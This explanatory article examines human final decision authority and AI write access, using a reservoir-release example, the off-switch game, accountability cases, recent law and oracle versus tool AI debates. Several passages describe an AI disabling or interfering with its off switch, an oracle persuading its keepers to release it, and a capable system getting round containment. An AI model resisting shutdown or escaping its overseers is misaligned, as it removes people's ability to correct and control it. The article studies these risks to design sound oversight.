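# Human final decision authority and limits on AI write access

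## What it means to keep the final decision and to withhold write access

Human final decision authority and limits on write access are two ways of restricting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may do. A person with final decision authority keeps the recognised right to choose the action taken, including the right to reject the system's recommendation. A limit on write access stops the system from changing things outside itself, for example by editing a record, sending a message or moving a machine. Both are responses to software that can now work through more courses of action than the people it serves, and do it faster, so that people must decide how much of the resulting choice to hand over.

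People who want "humans in control" of AI often ask both that humans keep the final decision and that the system be denied write access. These restrictions are separate, and an organisation can get one right and the other badly wrong. Who decides depends mostly on the organisation's rules and habits, while what the system can alter depends mostly on passwords, network connections and software permissions.

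### A reservoir and its adviser

Suppose a public agency runs a reservoir above several towns. Before a big storm, it can release water early, which makes room for the flood but loses water that may be needed in a dry summer. Or it can hold the water and risk the reservoir filling too fast. The agency has an AI that simulates hundreds of rainfall scenarios, estimates how high the reservoir and the river would rise in each, and recommends how much water to release. A duty engineer reads the recommendation on a screen.

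The invented agency closely resembles a real one. At Lake Mendocino in northern California, the local water agency, Sonoma Water, built a conventional model (no machine learning) that does much of this job. CW3E, a weather research centre at the University of California San Diego, explains the steps in *Section 2.7 Reservoir Management Tools*. The model takes a set of possible river flows from the regional forecast centre and runs each one through the reservoir separately. It uses the results to calculate the risk that storage will pass a critical threshold on each of the next 15 days. It then calculates a schedule of releases using a curve of tolerable risk, which allows no risk for the first four days. People take over from there. Slides from the Western States Water Council (2022) place an operator from the US Army Corps of Engineers between the model's proposed release and the release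 decision. The dam's revised manual keeps that arrangement. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025), the Corps may store an extra 11,650 acre-feet at its own discretion when forecasts and decision tools indicate that it is safe.

Florida has a version that uses AI. FIU News' *New AI flood model gives water managers up-to-the-minute decision-making tool* describes a Florida International University model that runs flood scenarios in seconds, while physics-based simulations can take close to an hour. The model then suggests strategies to water managers. *FIDLAR* (2024), from the same university, shows one way to produce such suggestions. One neural network writes a schedule of early water releases and another evaluates it. The developers train the evaluating network first, then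 use its feedback to train the one that writes schedules.

### The terms

The duty engineer has *final decision authority* if she may order 50 cubic metres a second when the AI recommends 200, and nobody may overrule her just because she disagreed with the AI. An *advisory AI* supplies analysis, forecasts or recommendations and leaves people to make the decision and carry it out, so here it would only display its recommendation of 200. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a plan for the Brazilian armed forces, proposes this arrangement at the strategic level, where the AI would produce only analyses and scenarios, and general officers and the Ministry of Defense would make every decision.

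*External data* means the records, files, settings and messages outside the AI system that other people or machines rely on. It includes the gate settings, the release log and the warning sent to the towns downstream. It does not include the scratch files where the AI keeps its half-finished simulations.

*Read-only access* lets a system inspect external data without changing it, as when the AI looks up the current lake level. *Write access* lets it create, change, delete or send external data, including commands to equipment, such as an order to open a gate by half a metre. Both are ordinary computing terms. The *access type* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary lists read, write, execute, append, modify, delete and create as examples, so an administrator can grant one and refuse the rest. NIST defines a read as a flow of information from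 the system to whoever requested it. The *write* entry in ATIS's telecommunications glossary describes the opposite flow, from whoever acts to the thing acted upon.

The boundary of "read-only" is less clear than those definitions suggest, because even an AI that only gives advice has to put its output somewhere. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a read-only system that scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. Posting to a dashboard is strictly a write, but they class the system as read-only because it cannot alter any system of record. That seems reasonable as long as only people read the dashboard. If the flood agency's gate controller also took its target figure from such a dashboard every ten minutes, the AI would be operating the gates, even if its permissions were still labelled read-only.

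An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, gives the pocket calculator as a narrow example. The flood agency's AI is an oracle if it returns a release figure when the engineer asks for one and otherwise does nothing. An *agent* acts to complete a task or reach a goal. If it were told to keep the lake below a certain level, it would open and close gates until the storm had passed. An agent can also pursue a goal without write access, for example by running query after query to find out which rain gauge has failed.

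*Containment* means limiting the channels through which an AI system can affect anything outside its computing environment. The agency might run the AI on a computer with no connection to the gates or the internet. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, count people among the channels, since a user can act on what a text-only system produces. By their account, isolating the computer still leaves the duty engineer as an open channel.

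A *firewall* is a barrier that lets through only the messages or operations that a fixed rule permits. For example, it might admit weather data and block every command to the gate motors. NIST defines the term more narrowly, as a gateway between networks. Such a gateway can be one part of containment, but it may not stop an AI from rewriting an agency's records, because permissions on the release log itself usually determine whether the AI's account can edit it.

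### Where the two questions cross

Put together, the two questions give the flood agency four possible arrangements.

| | The system cannot change gate settings or records | The system can change gate settings and records |
|---|---|---|
| **A person decides** | The AI displays a recommended release. The engineer chooses a figure, sets the gates and fills in the log. | The AI prepares the gate command and the log entry, and carries them out only after the engineer approves. |
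| **The AI decides** | Agency rules oblige the engineer to set the gates to the AI's figure. She does the work and has no say. | The AI picks the release, moves the gates and writes the log. The engineer watches and can interrupt. |

The engineer can interrupt even in the table's bottom right-hand cell, so the line between the rows needs careful definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies autonomy by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The table's line falls between approver and observer. An action can't start until an approver agrees to it, but it goes ahead unless an observer objects, and by then some of the water may be halfway to the towns.

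Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rule-based to Agentic*, built something close to the bottom right-hand cell and tested it in a simulation of a city drainage system in eastern China. Two language-model agents read official rain warnings and chose when to run seven pumps, with no person approving each step. A final check switched to the existing control scheme whenever an action broke the operating rules. Across ten recorded storms, the agents cut flooding and sewer overflow by 69.1 to 90.6 per cent compared with that scheme.

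Designers routinely plan for the top right-hand cell, where a system has the power to act but does not use it on its own. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) sets out five levels of autonomy, and at the third a system may take a consequential action only after a human approves it or an equivalent outside confirmation arrives. Safin and Balta call their version a "supertool", which can update a database or send a formal notice, with a human triggering every step.

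How reliably such a system waits for approval depends on where the agency enforces the restriction. If the AI holds the gate password and has only been told to ask first, the engineer's authority depends on the AI following instructions. A gate controller that refuses any command without her code removes that dependence. Safin and Balta make the same point about limits built into a tool, which rejects forbidden requests regardless of how the model behaves.

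An AI without write access can also determine the outcome in practice, even when a person keeps the final decision. In the top left-hand cell, where the AI can alter nothing, the engineer may have followed its recommendation on each of the last 400 occasions. She can still refuse, but someone predicting the next release would need only the AI's figure. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the business executive Tony Bader describes recruiters, credit officers and procurement directors in this position. Each approves the final decision, but software has already ranked the options, filtered the evidence and set the default.

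Still, one can't tell from 400 agreements alone whether the engineer checked every figure and the AI was right each time, or whether she had stopped thinking. The latter would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to its rejection.

Some of the influence on the operator comes from people rather than the machine. At Lake Mendocino, developers chose the tolerance curve by testing 1,773 candidates on data from 1985 to 2010. CW3E reports that any curve that led to even one simulated spill scored zero, because reservoir operators had expressed a strong aversion to spillway releases. Two curves tied for the best score, and the developers fitted a smooth line to the pair. The proposed release therefore reflects a human judgement about which outcomes matter most, made long before the operator on duty sees the proposal.

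A system can work unattended without deciding anything that matters. The flood AI might rerun its simulations all night and still leave the choice for people to make in the morning. Human approval also does not make an action reversible. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. A clerk can correct a wrong entry in the release log, but nobody can recover water that has left the dam, even if the engineer approved the release. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly contrasts an AI that commits changes to a source code repository, which people can undo, with one that sends control commands to a chemical plant.

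In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 language-model systems for running online services and sorted them by what their evaluations had covered rather than what their designers intended. Fourteen were copilots, which give advice that a person judges and carries out. Six investigated faults with read-only access, and two had write access within tight limits. The audit covers published research, so it provides little evidence about what companies have connected to their own servers without announcing it.

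### The positions and what divides them

Four positions on these arrangements recur, along with an objection to all the restrictions they propose.

- People must decide: a person who can answer for the outcome should choose the action, however good the AI's advice.
- AI should answer but not act: a system that only answers questions can affect the world only through people who read the answers and may ignore them.
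- AI may act within narrow permissions: a system may change external data if it holds only the permissions its present task needs (least privilege) and if consequential changes wait as drafts for separate approval.
- AI should decide where it decides better: once a system makes better choices than people do, a human veto mostly adds error and delay, and the choice should pass to the system.
- The objection: a system far more capable than its overseers would get round any of these restrictions, by persuading the people who hold the keys or by finding a channel they had not thought to close.

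Some of this disagreement is about values, which no experiment can settle. A resident downstream might want an elected body to be accountable for the flood gates even if the AI managed water releases slightly better on average. But much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact.

The duty engineer's veto protects the towns if she catches the AI's mistakes more often than she overrides its good recommendations. If she does the reverse, the AI alone would decide better than she does with its advice. The case for keeping her veto then has to rest on accountability, and its defenders ought to say how much protection the towns lose.

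Whether a person still controls a decision that AI has prepared depends on how reliably people notice bad recommendations before approving them. If they notice them reliably, the top row of the table describes a real safeguard. If they mostly don't, the formal difference between the top and bottom rows hardly changes how the dam is operated.

The same error may lead to a wrong figure on a screen or, if the system has write access, a wrong command to a gate. The dispute is over how often withholding write access would have prevented harm from such errors. Recorded failures can help answer this for systems that people have already connected to real data. They bear only indirectly on the objection, which concerns systems far more capable than any for which records exist.

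## The case for keeping the final decision with people

An agency might leave the final decision to release water from a reservoir to its duty engineer rather than to an AI. The argument for doing so can rest on her judgement, her responsibility, or what the agency owes the towns downstream. Only the argument from her judgement depends on her improving the AI's choices.

### What a veto is worth

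*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a small game between a person and a robot to find out when the robot would let the person switch it off. The same calculations also show how much a veto is worth to the person who holds it.

The robot can take an action whose value to the person is U, while doing nothing is worth zero. It first chooses whether to act at once, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields zero; or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields zero.

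The robot's only aim is the person's benefit, but it is unsure what U is. If it chooses alone, it acts when U is positive on average and otherwise does nothing. That gives it max(E[U], 0), where E is the average over everything it thinks possible. If it waits, a rational person who knows U allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the average result is E[max(U, 0)]. Now, max(U, 0) is never smaller than U and never smaller than zero. Its average therefore can't be smaller than E[U] or zero either:

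E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Waiting for the person's yes or no never makes the robot do worse, and it makes the robot do strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information, here the person's answer, can't on average hurt a decision-maker who uses it rationally.

Suppose the flood AI proposes a large early release. Its weather forecast is about right, but it has no information on how badly farmers will need the stored water this summer. It estimates that the release is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and -20 with probability 0.3. Releasing at once is worth 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, so an AI acting alone would go ahead. The engineer spent last week in meetings with the farmers and knows which case holds. She allows the release only in the good case, which raises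 the average value to 0.7 × 10 = 7.

Now suppose she is wrong with probability e in both the good case and the bad case. The good case adds 7(1 - e) and the bad case subtracts 6e, so the result with her veto is 7 - 13e. This is higher than the AI's 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so her veto is still worth having even if she gets four decisions in ten wrong.

That bar is low only because this AI is a poor decision-maker, getting 1 out of a possible 7 by itself. If the agency has a better AI, whose proposals are good 95 per cent of the time, and the payoffs stay at +10 and -20, the AI acting alone yields 8.5, a perfect veto yields 9.5, and a veto with error rate e yields 9.5 - 10.5e. The veto improves on the AI alone only if e is below about 0.095. An engineer who is wrong one time in five therefore adds 3.4 in the original example but subtracts 1.1 in this one. The better the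 AI is, the more accurate the person must be for the veto to help.

The kind of mistake she makes also matters. If she blocks a share *a* of the good proposals and lets through a share *b* of the bad ones, the veto in the original example yields 7 - 7*a* - 6*b*.

| Reviewer | Good proposals blocked | Bad proposals allowed | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0% | 0% | 7.0 |
| Wrong one time in five | 20% | 20% | 4.4 |
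| Wrong mostly when little is at stake | 27% | 12% | 4.4 |
| Trusting | 10% | 50% | 3.3 |
| Allows everything | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Blocks everything | 100% | 0% | 0.0 |

An engineer who allows everything leaves the agency with 1, the same as the AI would have achieved without her, so in the algebra she does neither good nor harm. In a real agency she may do harm, because other people believe that somebody is checking.

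The third row uses the model of a fallible person that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues adopt. The chance that she allows an action is 1/(1 + exp(-U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person, and the table sets β at 10. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they prove that the gain from waiting is

σ²E[π′] - |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how steeply the person's chance of allowing an action rises with its value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrides the robot's best guess. The gain is large when the robot is unsure and her choices closely follow the action's value. It turns negative when the robot is confident and her overrides are close to random. The paper's example is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where putting an off switch within the child's reach would be irresponsible.

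Several assumptions hold this result up, and some of them look shaky for an AI that analyses scenarios.

The robot in the game wants only what is good for the person. An AI with some other aim has no such reason to wait. This weakens the argument about who should decide less than one might expect, because the agency has more reason to want a veto when the AI's aims differ from its own. However, the agency can no longer count on the AI to respect that veto.

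The person in the game also knows whether the action is good. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and let the AI hold information that the person lacks. They found that the best strategy for the pair sometimes has the AI avoid being switched off, even when the person is perfectly rational. Better communication never lowered the expected payoff, but limited communication could make the AI defer less often. This seems a serious problem for the reservoir case. The engineer knows about the farmers, but the AI has simulated hundreds of storms and she has seen only a summary of them. If the case for releasing water depends on those simulations, she may refuse a good proposal because she can't check the reason for it in time.

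Her answer is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then choose for itself. So someone who wants the AI to decide could accept the theorem and tell the engineer to type in what she knows about the farmers. The reply is that the game also assumes people can't write down everything they value. That's plausible for a quarrel over summer water, where people may recognise a bad plan even if they couldn't have listed beforehand what would make it bad, but much less plausible for a pump's temperature limit.

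Finally, the game is played once, and waiting does no harm in it. In a flash flood, the agency would have to subtract the harm done by waiting from 7 - 13e.

The robot must also be genuinely uncertain about what people want. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a 2025 paper, extends the analysis to people who reason imperfectly. In that setting, a robot with no uncertainty about what they want will interfere with its off switch. Designers can't fix this by making the AI doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that extra doubt reduced that value more when the robot had many actions available, as an AI that ranks hundreds of release schedules does.

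None of this algebra supplies a value for e. Only experiments on people with AI advice can do that.

### Who answers for the decision

If an early release of water sweeps away a campsite, the towns can summon the engineer, demand an explanation and have her dismissed. They can switch the software off, but it has no career to lose and can't be shamed. On this view, the final decision should stay with someone who can be held accountable for it, even if that person doesn't improve the decision.

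*AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, leaves the final decision to a person. The machine ranks applicants and prepares a queue, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". A person judges the cases, sets the weights the machine uses and can request an explanation of any ranking. The reasoning is that technology can change quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but should change slowly where a mistake means someone loses their aid. The designers adopted this position before testing anything and validated the model on an artificial population, so the paper provides no evidence that applicants fare better under the rule.

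*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports on interviews about who should receive a donated kidney. Some participants hoped that AI would correct for human flaws, but most wanted a person to make the final decision, according to the paper. It cites only six of at least 20 interviewees by participant number to support this, so "most" may be an overstatement.

One worry is that the person who answers for the decision may not have controlled it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

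Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off cooling water to part of the plant. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and coolant drained away. Valves that should have let backup water through had been closed since a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. Operators had to infer the water level from a different tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

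Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error, and a presidential commission later wrote that the event would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish points out that the plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to take shortcuts when testing the valves. The operators made the critical choice, but they based it on information that other people had arranged.

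She finds a similar pattern in the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber car in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety braking was off because the car was in autonomous mode. Days after the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the safety driver. The driver had been looking down, perhaps at a phone, and so may well have been partly to blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that almost never required her to act, and of taking over instantly when it did.

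The flood agency could easily do the same to its engineer by showing her a recommendation drawn from hundreds of simulations and asking her to sign it within 90 seconds.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents and related policies. He concludes that people mostly can't do the supervising these policies ask of them, and that the policies do further harm by making it acceptable to adopt systems that nobody would trust unsupervised. The agency and the vendor can praise the algorithm as better than human judgement, then say the human is responsible when someone complains. Austria's public employment service, for instance, promoted an algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as a mere second opinion when critics objected.

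Green's clearest example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they kept discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. But courts have no reason to buy the tool if its scores may only accompany sentences that judges would have reached anyway. To improve sentences, the scores have to change some of them, which the court had promised they would not do.

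He is just as sceptical of guidance that treats frequent disagreement with the algorithm as a sign of real oversight. If an agency expects its staff to overrule a tool all the time, it should repair the tool or stop using it.

I think these criticisms defeat the simple version of the accountability argument, in which a signature is enough, but they are weaker against a more careful version.

Blame doesn't always fall on the nearest operator. Elish cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that delivered massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Its screen showed technicians that no dose had been given when one had. By the time the press reported the story, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. So an agency that wants to hold the right people responsible can investigate before it names anyone,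 and ask what the operator could see. The engineer would answer for her choice, her managers for the time and information they gave her, and the vendor for the model.

Removing the engineer wouldn't leave a better person to blame, either. Elish draws on Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 account of why computing weakens accountability. Two of the reasons Nissenbaum lists are that people blame the computer and that companies own software without accepting liability for it. An agency that let the AI decide could use both excuses. Defenders of AI decision-making would need to say who loses their job after a bad release, and "whoever approved the system" is a reasonable answer only if somebody did approve it.

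Green rejects both blanket bans on government algorithms and government reliance on autonomous ones. His alternative, institutional oversight, requires an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that any human supervision it plans will work. The public must then have a chance to review that justification, and the agency can't use the algorithm without democratic approval. People therefore keep final authority over whether to use the system at all. This review would have been the right place to stop COMPAS if the tool was as bad as Green thinks, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose a release at night when the forecast is wrong.

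Training could help a reviewer make the choice at two in the morning. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column in The Straits Times, notes that airlines teach pilots how their automation fails and encourage them to fly by hand now and then. But it also warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than an obvious lack of it. An airline also spends far more on a pilot than most agencies will spend on a reviewer.

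### What an agency owes the people affected

Some people would object to letting the AI decide even if it were more accurate than the engineer and the agency had settled who takes the blame. They think a public body that refuses someone a benefit, or floods someone's field, owes that person more than a correct decision.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) bases this case on administrative law, which requires public agencies to act within the law, give reasons, be open about their methods, let people take part and submit to review. Accuracy is necessary for legitimate decisions, it argues, but not sufficient, since citizens accept an agency's power partly because it follows those procedures. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) argues from dignity and calls for real human oversight of credit, health care, employment, criminal justice and access to essential services, along with rights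 to an explanation and to challenge the result.

A welfare officer is supposed to apply the same rules to everyone and also to notice when the rules don't fit a particular person. Green describes these demands as permanently in tension. An algorithm can apply rules consistently, but it can't depart from them for a case its designers never imagined. Green cites Reuben Binns's view that justice to the individual requires human judgement where a decision involves ethics and context. He also cites Aziz Huq's doubts about a general right to a human decision, and accepts that such a right may be inadvisable.

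An invented case shows why someone might have such doubts. Suppose 10,000 families apply for emergency housing, and the AI would wrongly refuse 200 of them while officers would wrongly refuse 300. If officers decide, 100 more families are denied a home they were entitled to. Those families might reasonably ask how they benefited from having a person decide. A defender of human decisions can answer that all 10,000 families got a hearing, but she has to justify the policy to those 100 families too.

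It also isn't clear that these arguments call for a human *decision*. An agency could let an AI make the initial choice and still publish its rules, give reasons for every refusal and let people appeal to an officer. *Personal Data as a Human Right* asks that people keep "final say or review", which are two very different arrangements. Green explains why review on request is the weaker one. The family has to know that it can complain and have the means to do so, and it may wait a long time without a home while someone considers the complaint.

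The rule in *AllotNet* suggests a compromise that seems better than either extreme. The machine does the ranking and planning, and people review every refusal before it takes effect, without waiting for a complaint. As applied to the veto example, this focuses human attention on the error that harms the applicant most. The compromise would still fail if officers approved the refusals without checking them.

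This argument is harder to apply to the reservoir, because a release affects whole towns at once and nobody can hold a hearing with each household while the lake is rising. Residents could reasonably claim a say, beforehand, in how much flood risk the agency will accept to save water for the summer. At Lake Mendocino, the tolerance curve sets that level of risk. An elected board that debated and adopted such a curve might give residents most of what legitimacy requires, whether or not a person then decided each release.

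### What law and policy reserve to people

Laws on this subject generally require less than a final decision by a human, though Green found some that come close. At the time of his survey, Canada's federal government required a person to make the final decision when an agency used a high-risk system. Washington State allowed its agencies to use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". None of the policies that called for meaningful oversight defined it.

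Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions about people that rest "solely" on automated processing. Green thought the word "solely" created a loophole, since an organisation could avoid the restriction by adding an employee to rubber-stamp the output.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole on 7 December 2023, in *OQ v Land Hessen*. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to lenders. A bank, not SCHUFA, made the loan decision in this case, but the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by Michalsons).

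Verfassungsblog (2023) gives two of the court's reasons. First, the German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so in practice the score determined the outcome. Second, if only the bank's action counted as a decision, people would lose the right to learn about the logic behind the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it. The prohibition has exceptions, and the judges sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether an exception in German law applied.

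This is the legal counterpart of the engineer who has followed the AI 400 times in a row. Under the ruling, the test is how much the recommendation settles in practice, even if a person has the formal right to refuse it. The ruling does not define how much reliance counts as "strongly". It presumably covers a bank that follows the score in 99 cases out of 100, while a bank that follows it in 70 could argue that it is not covered. The ruling might also cover a careful lender that checks every case but buys a very good score, because the lender would rarely find a reason to disagree with it.

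The EU's AI Act regulates how high-risk AI systems are designed and supervised. As *AllotNet* notes, these include any AI that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential benefits. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of such systems. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, describes the required overseer as someone with the competence, training and authority to override the system. This person can intervene but does not have to make every decision. She complains that nobody has said who this person is or how to enforce the requirement, and that companies often give the job to experienced staff they had let go and then rehired as contractors. Her piece is an opinion column, but Green also complains that oversight is undefined.

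These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying only on AI to fire or discipline workers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. He had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, objecting that it burdened firms "using even the most innocuous tools" and that he first wanted to see how the state's forthcoming privacy rules on automated decisions worked (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). Businesses must comply with those rules from 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Governor Vetoes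 Bill That Would Have Required Employers To Provide Notice*.

The new act specifies what the human has to do, which many of the policies in Green's survey did not. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains the steps. If an employer relies "primarily" on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, a person must corroborate the output using the information behind it or other evidence, such as personnel records or witness interviews. The employer may not use output that the reviewer can't corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The worker must receive written notice that the employer relied on such a system and that a person checked the result, and can ask for a description of the personal data involved.

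National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and flags chronic absence. The reviewer opens the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag as grounds for dismissal.

That is a good test of whether a reviewer adds anything, because the file contains a fact that the software didn't have, as with the engineer who knows about the farmers. The word "primarily" is the weak point, since an employer can claim that the software was only one consideration among several. Workers will also depend on officials to dispute such claims. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), the labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors would enforce the bill, which gives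 workers no right to sue under it.

Published accounts differ on when the act takes effect. The article with the timecard example gives 1 January 2027 for both the act and a companion law on layoffs. The more likely date is 1 July 2027, because the National Law Review article that sets out the reviewer's duties dates each law separately and gives that date for this one.

California also reserved some professional judgements for people in the same round of legislation. Hospitals and clinics may not let AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, PYMNTS reports. Lawyers may not hand core work such as drafting briefs entirely to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*.

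Military policy requires less human control than the public debate implies. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. A commander could satisfy it by choosing the area, the time and the type of target, then letting the weapon select targets within those limits. Even where a person does approve each strike, The Straits Times column raises doubts about how much control remains once software has multiplied the targets and cut the time for each from hours to minutes or seconds.

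When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the two largest AI powers affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no inspections or penalties, and it covers only the decision itself. Either country could therefore keep to it while an AI interpreted the radar, estimated the chance of an attack and recommended a response to a leader with a few minutes to choose.

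## The case for AI that answers questions but does not act

Giving the engineer the final decision does not stop an AI from sending messages or moving equipment between her decisions. Supporters of oracles, which are AIs that only answer questions, would restrict the AI itself because they think an oracle is easier to make safe than an AI that acts. Some have also designed training methods meant to leave an oracle with no reason to influence its readers.

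### Why an oracle might be easier to make safe

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined oracles far more capable than people in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, explains why an oracle might be worth building even if confining it isn't enough to make it safe.

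Libertarians, communists, environmentalists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to act on different principles, and each would consider it safe only if it had most of that group's values built in. But they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. The paper uses the length of the description of a safe AI as a rough measure of how hard it is to build. A description of human values would be very long, and an oracle doesn't need one, so the paper estimates that a safe autonomous AI is many orders of magnitude harder to build. It advises readers not to take that estimate too literally.

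Farmers around the reservoir want water in August, campsite owners want a dry riverbank and anglers want a steady flow. An AI that ran the gates would have to weigh these interests against each other. All three groups could accept an AI that only predicted how high the reservoir would be on Thursday if the agency released 50 cubic metres a second.

They would find it harder to agree on the answer to "How much should we release?", because no figure is correct until someone has decided how bad a flooded campsite is compared with a failed crop. So the argument works well for forecasts but much less well for recommendations, which are often what people want from an adviser. The argument also doesn't settle who gets to ask the questions. Owners could use an oracle selfishly, as the paper acknowledges, and a farmers' cooperative with private access to excellent forecasts might do very well at its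 neighbours' expense.

Since an oracle might talk its keepers into releasing it, the paper adds further checks, including asking only questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and verifying a random sample of the answers. The testers pick the sample after the oracle has replied, so it can't behave differently on the questions they will check. If they verify a thousand answers and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent, but an oracle that had answered 100,000 questions could still have got nearly 300 wrong. The method is also useless for questions that people couldn't answer themselves, where they most need help.

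Another check is to put the same question to several oracles that can't communicate. A lie then goes undetected only if they all happen to tell the same one. This is better at catching lies than mistakes, because oracles trained on the same rainfall records may well share an error.

### Tools and the long list

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, Holden Karnofsky argued that people worried about AI had overlooked a simpler option than a confined oracle. Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this option a tool. In his account, an agent and a tool both calculate which action would most increase some chosen quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool only displays it, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it finds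 a route and leaves the driving to the user. It does not need to be confined, since it has no goal of driving the car itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012) that route planning is an easy case, because drivers mostly care about time and distance and already know what following a route involves. A plan for something more complicated has too many effects to display them all, so the program has to choose which to show. Choosing well depends on what people care about, and giving a program that knowledge is much of what makes a safe agent hard to build.

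Armstrong's post *Tools versus agents* (2012) raises a related problem. A tool may list thousands of plans for a person to choose from, and the list doesn't show the plans' side effects.

Suppose the flood AI scores 5,000 release schedules on peak river height and on water saved for the summer. An engineer who spent five minutes on each would need more than 17 days, but the storm arrives in three, so she reviews only the top ten. Those ten are the most likely to cause damage that the scores don't measure, because a schedule that sacrifices something unscored has more room to do well on the two scored goals. Perhaps all ten hold the lake steady by shutting off the river for six hours at a time, which strands fish, but the engineer sees only two high scores that don't account for this harm.

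The agency could add a column for fish, but someone would have to think of every column that matters. If it instead let the AI decide which side effects to mention, the engineer would depend on the AI's grasp of what people value, as Yudkowsky warned. A defender of tool AI can reply that she is free to ask more questions, and that an AI able to simulate the flood could probably tell her about the fish. That is an advantage over an agent, which might already have shut the gates, but it only helps if she thinks to ask.

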